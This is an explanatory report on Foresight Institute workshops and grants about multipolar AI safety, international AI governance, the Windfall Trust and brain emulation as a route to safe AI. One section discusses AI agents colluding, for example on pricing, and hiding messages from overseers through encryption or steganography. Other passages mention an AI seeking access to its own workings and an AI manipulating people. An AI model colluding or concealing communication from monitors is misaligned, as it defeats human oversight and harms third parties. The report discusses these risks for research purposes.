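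In simulations with randomly generated games, people's welfare rose with each of the four scores. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability from limited observations. An observer who has only seen agents fail to cooperate can't tell whether they could have done better. The researchers' method also requires watching the agents act both alone and together. A regulator trying to measure how well commercial AI agents cooperate would have the same difficulty, and few companies would rearrange their systems to help.

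Hammond's talk had the same title as the paper, so the research was already under way in July 2023. The paper's acknowledgements list other funders and don't mention Foresight.

### Preventing collusion without preventing cooperation

Hammond also told the workshop that researchers needed ways to detect collusion and to design rules that discourage it. Delegation games capture only part of this problem, because they include only the welfare of people who have an agent. If two shops' pricing agents agree to charge more, both owners gain and the outcome counts as a success in the model, even though customers pay higher prices.

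One of the winning groups at the same workshop worked on collusion among agents. Foresight Institute reports that the group considered how agents might hide messages through encryption or steganography, which conceals a message inside innocent-looking text. The group proposed to list the known methods of collusion, simulate agents under different rules to see which made collusion more common, and look for ways to block those methods. They were particularly interested in private communication channels and lasting identities. Their suggested remedies included giving agents more varied goals, replacing agents regularly, and adding agents that monitor the others and encourage competition.

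A standard repeated game shows why replacing agents might break up collusion. Suppose two agents each earn 3 points a round by colluding. An agent that cheats earns 5 once, after which its partner never trusts it again and each earns 1 a round. If the chance of another round is always p, colluding earns an expected total of 3/(1 − p) and cheating earns 5 + p/(1 − p). Colluding earns at least as much as cheating when p is 0.5 or more. If an operator replaces agents often enough to push p below 0.5, cheating becomes the better choice and the collusion should collapse.

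The calculation is the same if the two agents are cooperating on something useful, such as keeping a delivery agreement. The group acknowledged that its measures might also prevent cooperation people want. It also warned that tools for detecting collusion could become tools for surveillance, a serious objection at a workshop where other participants were promoting private communication. Members also found it hard to understand collusion on a very small scale. Running simulations first, as proposed, seems sensible because they could show whether any rule reduces harmful cooperation more than useful cooperation.

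### International rules and war games

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI spoke in May 2024 about what governments could do. MIRI thought it unlikely that anyone would solve the technical problem of alignment before AGI arrived, so it wanted regulation to allow more time. Thiergart thought a single set of rules was more likely in a unipolar world. In a multipolar one, different powers would write different rules and need international bodies to coordinate them. A multipolar world might have more varied defences and faster innovation, but it could also lead to an arms race or to countries competing to have the weakest rules.

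Thiergart and four other participants then drafted an international system with three levels:

| Risk of the model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| High | Shared international computing centre with strict security, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN |
| Medium | International monitoring and classification |
| Low | National rules, with standard controls on computing power |

An institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency would set the standards, and the shared centre would be in a politically neutral place. The group proposed attracting both major powers and smaller countries by offering access to frontier models and a share of the benefits. Enforcement would rely on control of computing hardware. In 2018, Duettmann and colleagues had doubted that anyone could reliably monitor AGI developers, partly because nobody knew what hardware AGI would need.

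The comparison with CERN is only partly helpful, because CERN attracts physicists by having equipment they can't afford alone and doesn't need to stop anyone else from building an accelerator. The AI centre would give little protection unless countries also agreed not to develop high-risk models elsewhere. Someone would also have to judge a model's risk before it is trained, when its abilities are uncertain. According to Foresight Institute, the group had not yet worked out who would pay for the centre, how to build it, how to divide its resources, or how to govern military AI. The military question may be the hardest, because governments are least willing to share the systems they consider most important for their security.

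The plan also conflicts with Miller's, because it would concentrate the most powerful AI in one place. Another 2024 group worked on systemic risks and drew a flow chart in which smaller problems led to extinction, excessive state control or anarchy. Strong international control reduces the risk of anarchy but may increase the risk of excessive state power. The group proposed "risk observatories" to watch for early signs of trouble, such as job losses or declining trust caused by deepfakes.

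Xiaohu Zhu of the Center for Safe AGI and Yudhister Kumar of MATS, a research training programme, wanted international evaluation standards based on mathematical proof. They planned a specialised language for stating and proving safety properties. They admitted that they lacked experts in both mathematical logic and AGI safety, and that others might take a long time to learn the method.

David Abecassis of Accenture and Vickram Premakumar of AE Studio proposed war games about a race to launch AGI. Language models would play some of the countries and companies, act as opponents designed for a particular client, and judge the results. A conventional war game takes days to play, but software could run the same crisis thousands of times under different assumptions. Abecassis and Premakumar wanted to influence AI developers, regulators and, through unclassified games, the public.

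However, a language model may not behave like a president under pressure, and running it thousands of times doesn't correct a bias shared by every run. The games would be more useful for finding possibilities that planners missed than for estimating how likely each one is. The pair also suggested cryptographic games that rivals could play together while learning only the general outcome. This would protect each side's secrets, but it couldn't stop a government from entering false information about its forces or plans.

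### The multi-agent grants

Foresight Institute lists six grants for multipolar AI in its May 2024 report. Three went to people who had attended the July 2023 workshop, and two of those grants were on subjects from it.

Keenan Pepper gave a talk in 2023 on embedded agency. An embedded agent is part of its environment, so its own actions or someone else's can change how it thinks. Theorists often picture an agent as separate from its environment instead, like a chess player outside the board. Pepper worried that an advanced AI would try to gain access to its own workings, because that would help with many goals, and that this might first happen on the internet. He asked for small, game-like environments where researchers could study such behaviour safely, including games that an agent can win only by revealing its internal state to its opponents. Foresight then funded him to build "Embedded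 Agency Playgrounds".

The 2023 workshop also had a group on boundaries, which tried to define the limits that separate people, cells, organisations and other entities in terms that machines could respect. One approach used Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of something from the outside, so that

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)

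For a cell, the blanket is roughly the membrane. Anyone who knows the membrane's exact state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the surroundings. Researchers could search unlabelled data for such boundaries. But the equation doesn't show which boundaries deserve respect, since a tumour could have a blanket too. The group's other approach addresses that question more directly, by describing boundaries in ways people understand and training AI with human feedback.

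Christopher Lakin attended the 2023 workshop, though Foresight's report doesn't name the group's members. With a Foresight grant, he held the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop in Austin, Texas, on 10–12 February 2024. Its 13 researchers produced a possible formal definition of "boundary protocols" and new research directions. One direction used Petri nets, diagrams of how separate processes run at the same time and depend on each other. The researchers also planned a more mathematical workshop for that April. Lakin's grant is the only one of the six for which the report lists results.

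David Bloomin, who attended in both years, received a grant for Metta, an open-source project that studies how cooperation emerges among AI agents in a simulated grid world. The agents have social ties such as kinship and mate choice. Animals can spread their own genes by helping relatives, and Metta tests whether similar ties lead learning agents to cooperate. But agents that favour their kin might treat outsiders worse, so the project would also need to study how they treat people.

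Foresight gave Toby Pilditch of the Transformative Futures Institute a grant for a computer model of many competing AI actors, which researchers could use to test scenarios and proposed policies. The model has the same purpose as the 2024 war games, but Foresight had funded it before that group met. Pilditch is not on either year's attendance list.

The remaining two grants paid for training. MATS planned to add scholars in cooperative and multipolar AI, with mentors such as Jesse Clifton and Caspar Oesterheld. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other complex sciences into AI safety, applied for money to support several more fellows working on multipolar safety in 2024. Training grants can bring more people into a small field, but it is hard to tell how much of the fellows' later work depended on the money.

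### The Windfall Trust

A project from the 2022 workshop addressed who would benefit if AI made a few companies extremely rich. Under a "windfall clause", an AI company promises to give away much of its profit if that profit ever reaches on the order of 1% of world output. Anna Yelizarova of the Future of Life Institute proposed a Windfall Trust to receive the money on behalf of humanity and pay it out as a basic income, starting with the poorest. One per cent of world output is roughly $1 trillion a year, which, divided equally, would give 8 billion people about $125 each or the poorest billion about $1,000 each.

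Duettmann and King record that Yelizarova, the lawyer Silke Elrifai and the mathematician Michael Freedman planned to compare legal forms including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and an Islamic charitable endowment. They put the cost at around $100,000, assuming free legal help, and expected a prototype within a year and a more sophisticated version after more than five years. In 2019, Hanson's session had considered the alternative of people buying insurance against losing their jobs to automation, with the insurers holding shares in AI companies. Insurance wouldn't depend on companies keeping a promise, but a local insurer might fail in the crisis it was meant to cover, so it would need global reinsurance.

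The trust took longer to set up than the group expected. In late 2024, the Future of Life Institute was still turning it into a separate nonprofit, with the goal of a universal income floor. The trust now mainly helps governments prepare for economic disruption. Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas* presents possible policies and doesn't mention a fund that would pay people. Bloomberg CityLab's speaker profile *Adrian Brown* describes the trust's chief executive as helping governments and institutions with employment, income protection and public finances. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, an issue of its newsletter on AI economics, covers an Anthropic proposal that includes wage insurance now and payments similar to a basic income only if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels.

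In August 2026, the trust received one of 14 grants that OpenAI awarded after more than 400 people and organisations responded to its call. According to OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the trust will use the money to expand its working groups on AI economic policy in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America, and to start an international one. Results are due in 2027.

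The Windfall Trust is the clearest case of a project from these workshops becoming a lasting organisation, but the 2022 workshop probably had little to do with it. Duettmann and colleagues had already listed institutions for spending windfall profits among the projects in development in 2019, and the Future of Life Institute was working on the legal questions by the time of the workshop.

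## Brain emulation and brain-computer interfaces as routes to safe AI

The security workshops looked for ways to restrain AI systems or balance them against each other. The two neurotechnology workshops considered whether people could build a different kind of AI instead. Their argument runs as follows:

1. AGI may arrive soon, and its goals may conflict with people's.
2. Software copied from a human brain would probably share human values.
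3. A concerted effort could make that software arrive much sooner.
4. Speeding up brain emulation could therefore make AGI less dangerous.

Foresight Institute adds that the plan works only if AGI isn't extremely close and the speed-up doesn't create new risks. Emulated people could then supervise other AI systems, work on alignment, or help humans compete with AGI.

A faithful copy of a person would be only as trustworthy as that person, and nobody knows how people would behave if they could copy themselves or think many times faster than normal. Such a copy would also probably be conscious. Robert Long of the Center for AI Safety told the Oxford workshop in 2023 that emulations are an easy case for moral consideration, which makes it harder to justify creating them as a workforce.

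### Timing, faster AGI and drifting values

Timing is probably the hardest problem. In Oxford, Lisa Thiergart had just cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Robert McIntyre of the brain preservation company Nectome thought a human upload was possible within five years, including a one-year scan of every synapse (junction between neurons) for less than $100 million. That now looks far too optimistic. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2025), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, calculated that $100 million worth of the fastest microscopes they considered would take 34 years to image a human brain, even on favourable assumptions.

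Rao records two replies from 2024: that cheaper emulations might be ready sooner, and that even a partial emulation might have a good influence on AGI development. The 2024 report doesn't explain how a partial emulation would have that influence.

Brain research might also help companies build AGI without making it safer. Participants in 2023 reached no consensus on this. Thiergart suggested keeping sensitive findings confidential, but the lo-fi group in 2024 wanted open data. Foresight now requires grantees to publish their code, data and results, so they can't keep such findings confidential.

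Maria Avramidou of Oxford raised a different problem in 2024. An emulation may start with human values, so nobody has to write them down, but emulations that can copy themselves are subject to natural selection. If 1% of them had values that made them multiply by a factor 10% higher each month than the rest, they would be a majority in just over four years. In Oxford, the economist Robin Hanson had described a possible result, an economy in which most emulations are copies of the most productive humans and work long hours for subsistence wages.

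Avramidou proposed shaping the environment so that emulations benefit from cooperating with humans. This might work, but someone would have to keep control of that environment while the emulations multiplied, so it replaces the problem of specifying values with the problem of governing a fast-growing population.

### Four routes and what they would cost

Participants in Berkeley compared four routes and drafted a project for each. Rao warns that the figures are rough and that not everyone agreed on them.

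| Route | Estimate in the comparison | Estimate in the group's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation | Human: $2–4 billion, about 10 years of research and 5 of construction | Mouse wiring map: $30–400 million, 2–5 years. Human map: billions, 5–15 years |
| Lo-fi emulation | Mouse: $20 million, 4 years. Human: $1–2 billion, 7 years | Mouse: $5–10 million. Human: up to 20 years |
| Interfaces and enhancement | Interface: over $1 billion, more than 5 years | Interface: over $1 billion. Embryo editing: under $100 million, within 5 years |
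| Prosocial neuroscience | $1 million to start, 3 years | The same |

Juan Benet of Protocol Labs gave the talk that introduces the comparison. He expected transformative brain-computer interfaces within three decades, and wanted a programme like Apollo or the Manhattan Project that would share data quickly and test ideas at scale. According to Rao, the participants worked out the estimates together, so they aren't Benet's own ranking.

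**Detailed emulation** starts from a preserved brain. Researchers slice or expand the tissue, image it finely enough to see synapses, and use software to trace every neuron, producing a map of the brain's wiring called a connectome. They then have to work out how each neuron behaves and run the whole network as software. Of the emulation routes, this one has the strongest case for preserving human values because it copies the most.

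Daniel Berger of Harvard described a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex that took up 1.4 million gigabytes and included about 150 million synapses. A whole human brain is roughly 1.2 million times as large as that sample. The Berkeley group's price for a mouse map, at most $400 million, is doubtful. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate of $200–300 million for imaging a mouse brain and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing, so the group's $400 million is plausible only if software does nearly all the checking.

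Even a perfect map of a brain's synapses might not be enough to emulate it. Barry Bentley of the Bioengineering Research Group told the Oxford workshop that, in the worm *C. elegans*, synapses connect only about 1% of the pairs of neurons whose activity is correlated. Some correlations come from indirect connections, but Bentley thought chemical signals outside synapses were also important. To study cheaply which details a scan can miss without ruining the emulation, one Oxford group proposed deleting information from an artificial neural network and testing whether software can restore its function. Researchers know exactly what the original network did, so they can measure the loss.

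**Lo-fi emulation** trains a model on behavioural and brain recordings to predict what an animal or person will do. Supporters hope it will produce human-like systems that work with ordinary AI tools and are easy to modify. An Oxford group proposed recording video and sound of a mouse's entire life and training a model on them. The group would then compare the model with the two-year-old mouse on new tasks, and scan the mouse's brain to check the result. It estimated the cost at about $10 million.

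*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, from emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary can imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one. Brain recordings contain much more information than a diary, but a lo-fi model trained on them could fail in the same way. It would be least reliable in situations unlike its training data, where its values matter most.

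The timetable for human brain emulation is also uncertain. Seven years might be soon enough to affect AGI, but twenty probably wouldn't be.

Brain-computer interfaces might help people work more closely with AI or supervise it better. The Berkeley group also considered gene editing, because more intelligent people might have a better chance of solving alignment. The group acknowledged that these people might equally build unsafe AI faster. Embryo editing looks quick only because the estimate stops at a baby's birth, and the child would need about two more decades to become a researcher.

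Brain-computer interfaces are far from what this plan needs. E.J. Chichilnisky of Stanford said that current retinal implants don't work well, partly because the retina has many cell types that send different signals to the brain. Linking a person's reasoning to an AI system would presumably be much harder. Jan Kirchner of OpenAI warned that people with direct connections to AI might still be at risk.

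The Oxford group on interfaces, which came third in the vote, wanted to run many small experiments and gradually concentrate on the best approaches. It proposed an upper confidence bound algorithm, which in its standard form gives each approach the score

average result + √(2 ln N / n)

where N is the number of experiments so far and n is the number on that approach. Suppose there have been 20 experiments. An approach that averaged 0.6 over ten trials scores about 1.37, while one that averaged 0.3 over two trials scores about 2.03, so the less familiar one goes next. The method needs a quick and honest measure of success. The group planned first experiments of under six months, but no experiment that short can show whether an interface reduces the risk from AGI.

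**Prosocial neuroscience** uses findings about empathy and social behaviour to design AI agents. The Berkeley group wanted to design agents that must keep themselves within safe limits, as animals do, and that also keep a simple model of their own attention. Diogo de Lucena of AE Studio reported that networks trained to model themselves became less complex, which might make them easier for other agents to predict. The group planned a benchmark to test whether such agents cooperate and avoid harming people.

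This is by far the cheapest route and doesn't require copying a brain. Its main weakness is that a system could understand people's feelings without caring about them, which would make it better at manipulation. Developers of mainstream AI might also ignore the method. The group hoped for a "negative alignment tax", meaning the safer systems would also be more capable, which would give companies a reason to use the method.

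### What the grants produced

Logan Collins of Washington University received a Foresight grant to combine two ways of imaging brain tissue. Expansion microscopy fills tissue with a gel that swells in water, so small structures become large enough to see. X-ray microscopes can then image large volumes quickly. In 2024, Collins thought this might make it possible to image an entire human brain within a year.

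Collins (2026), in *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy*, reports the first X-ray images of cell bodies in expanded tissue. A contractor expanded mouse cortex 18-fold, stained it with gold and sent it for scanning. By then the sample had shrunk to about 8 times its original size, which still enlarged cell bodies from about 10 to 80 micrometres. The images didn't show the thin branches that connect neurons. Collins mainly blames gold deposited in the wrong places, but the scanner was also too coarse. Each point in the image covered 2.95 micrometres, and a branch 0.1 micrometres wide would have grown to only 0.8.

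More powerful X-ray sources, called synchrotrons, would give finer images, but they might destroy the gel. They are also too slow for a human brain. Collins puts their current top speed at about half a cubic millimetre a minute. Expanding the tissue tenfold in each direction makes its volume a thousand times larger, so scanning a mouse brain would take about two years and a human brain about 4,600. Faster detectors would help, but the one-year goal is very far off. Foresight's $20,000 paid for the whole project, so the grant clearly produced a result, and quite a good one for the money.

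The group that won the Oxford vote planned to compare methods of imaging brains, at a cost of $5,000–50,000, and Foresight awarded it $3,000 for a follow-up workshop. Collins, Todd Huffman and Randall Koene, who had all been in Oxford, have published such a comparison, and a preprint existed by the Berkeley workshop. Collins and colleagues found that $100 million worth of microscopes could image a mouse brain in about eight months with electron microscopy, or in five days by expanding the tissue and using fast light microscopes. But nobody had yet tested the faster method at the required expansion. The paper is probably connected with the award, but this is unconfirmed because it thanks Anders Sandberg without mentioning Foresight. Koene's foundation, Carboncopies, presents the paper on its website.

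Catalin Mitelut of New York University received a grant to develop a "Turing test" for copies of animals. In the original Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person in conversation; Mitelut's version would test whether a model's behaviour matches that of a real rodent. Mitelut also planned to study whether such models capture what an animal values, and how they respond to inputs designed to fool them. This extra work is useful because a copy could move like a rat without having a rat's motives. No publication from the grant seems to have appeared. According to PL Network, a directory of technology companies and their staff, Mitelut has since founded Netholabs, a start-up that aims to build the first digital twins of rodents.

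Roman Bauer of the University of Surrey planned to grow a brain in software from a single cell instead of scanning a real brain. Each simulated cell would follow developmental rules, and researchers would compare the result with real tissue. *Calibration of stochastic, agent-based neuron growth models with approximate Bayesian computation*, published in 2024, covers an early step. The method runs a growth model with many possible settings and keeps those that produce neurons similar to real ones. The University of Surrey says the simulation reproduced the growth of some neurons, such as pyramidal cells in the hippocampus, but may need changes for other types. It's unclear whether Foresight's grant paid for this work. Even a complete version would grow a typical brain, so reproducing a particular person's memories or values would require further data.

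In 2024, Foresight also announced a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse brain, as part of a proposed $20 million programme, and promised to publish the rules in the following months. Neither its 2025 page on neurotechnology grants nor its 2026 call for emulation projects mentions the prize, which weakly suggests that it didn't go ahead.

### The new roadmap

The Oxford participants broadly agreed that the 2008 emulation roadmap needed an update, and Foresight planned to publish one at the 2024 workshop. In Berkeley, a group that included Sandberg, Koene and Thiergart was still planning the update and expected to need a few more months.

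The closest equivalent, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, came from a different team. Max Schons and Isaak Freeman began work on it in November 2024, and Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues released it in October 2025. The original version names only the Fieldcrest Foundation as funder, but the project page also lists Foresight. Three of its five authors, Freeman, Zanichelli and Philip Shiu, had taken part in the Berkeley workshop, and Foresight's *Neurotechnology for Safe AI Grant* lists Freeman and Schons as grantees. Foresight clearly contributed, but the amount is unknown.

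Zanichelli and colleagues found substantial progress in mapping neurons. The cost of reconstructing one fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At that price, the 70 million neurons of a mouse would still cost $7 billion. Recording live activity is further behind. No method captures every spike from more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare, so researchers often have to guess how the neurons in their maps behave.

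The report recommends first emulating worms, fish larvae and flies in great detail to find out which biological details matter, while developing cheaper tools for mammals. This plan is scientifically sensible, but it doesn't promise human emulations soon. Schons now considers human-scale emulation plausible within a lifetime, a much longer timeline than the Berkeley estimates. The report also leaves out ethics and mentions AI alignment only briefly, as a motive, whereas the Berkeley group had planned to cover uses in AGI safety. A later memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, draws on the report to address that question, including whether emulations could arrive before superintelligence.

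### Brain mapping and Foresight's plans since 2025

Several groups are trying to remove the imaging bottleneck. *Nondestructive X-ray tomography of brain tissue ultrastructure* (Bosch, Aidukas and colleagues, 2025) describes X-ray imaging that could scan millimetre-sized samples within days without slicing them. The Francis Crick Institute's *Can X-rays reveal how the brain is wired?* (2026) reports that the researchers hope to scan an entire mouse brain in a few years. If they succeed without expanding the tissue, Collins's method may become unnecessary.

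Eon Systems, where workshop participants Michael Andregg and Philip Shiu work, has adopted the safety argument as its mission. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* reports scans of 1.81 cubic millimetres of mouse brain and a rate of one cubic millimetre a month. At that rate, scanning a whole mouse brain would take about 42 years, although the company says it is speeding up. Eon also describes its model of a fruit fly's brain as "the first digital animal". That description is contentious. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) cites a *Verge* article headlined "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer". A wiring map from a real fly is a major achievement, but it doesn't show that the model has that fly's memories.

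Computing power is less of an obstacle to simulating a mouse brain. Dueweke (2025), in *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*, describes a supercomputer simulation of an entire mouse cortex. The simulation lets researchers run virtual experiments on diseases such as Alzheimer's, but it isn't a copy of a particular mouse's mind.

Foresight Institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* covers the 2025 gathering of about 60 people in San Francisco. Ed Boyden of MIT spoke on the route to whole brain simulation, and Andrew Payne of E11 Bio spoke on what brain mapping could achieve in five years. Ann Kennedy and Talmo Pereira spoke on modelling behaviour, which lo-fi emulation depends on. Interface companies had a larger presence than in Berkeley, with people from Neuralink, Synchron, Paradromics and Merge Labs. Foresight hasn't published new cost estimates from the workshop, so the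 2024 figures are still its most recent comparison of the four routes.

Foresight's funding preferences have changed since then. Its 2025 grant page favoured lo-fi emulation over "costly long-term research" and also invited work on interfaces and on AI models trained with brain data. Foresight Institute's *AI-first science*, part of the 2026 call, has a separate heading for whole brain emulation, covering both detailed and lo-fi work, but no longer has one for interfaces. Foresight still presents emulation as an alternative to misaligned AI and asks for concrete results within one to three years. A typical grant is up to $100,000, at most one twenty-thousandth of the lowest Berkeley estimate for a detailed human emulation. The call therefore suggests smaller projects, such as better brain preservation, cheaper proofreading and new ways to collect behavioural data.
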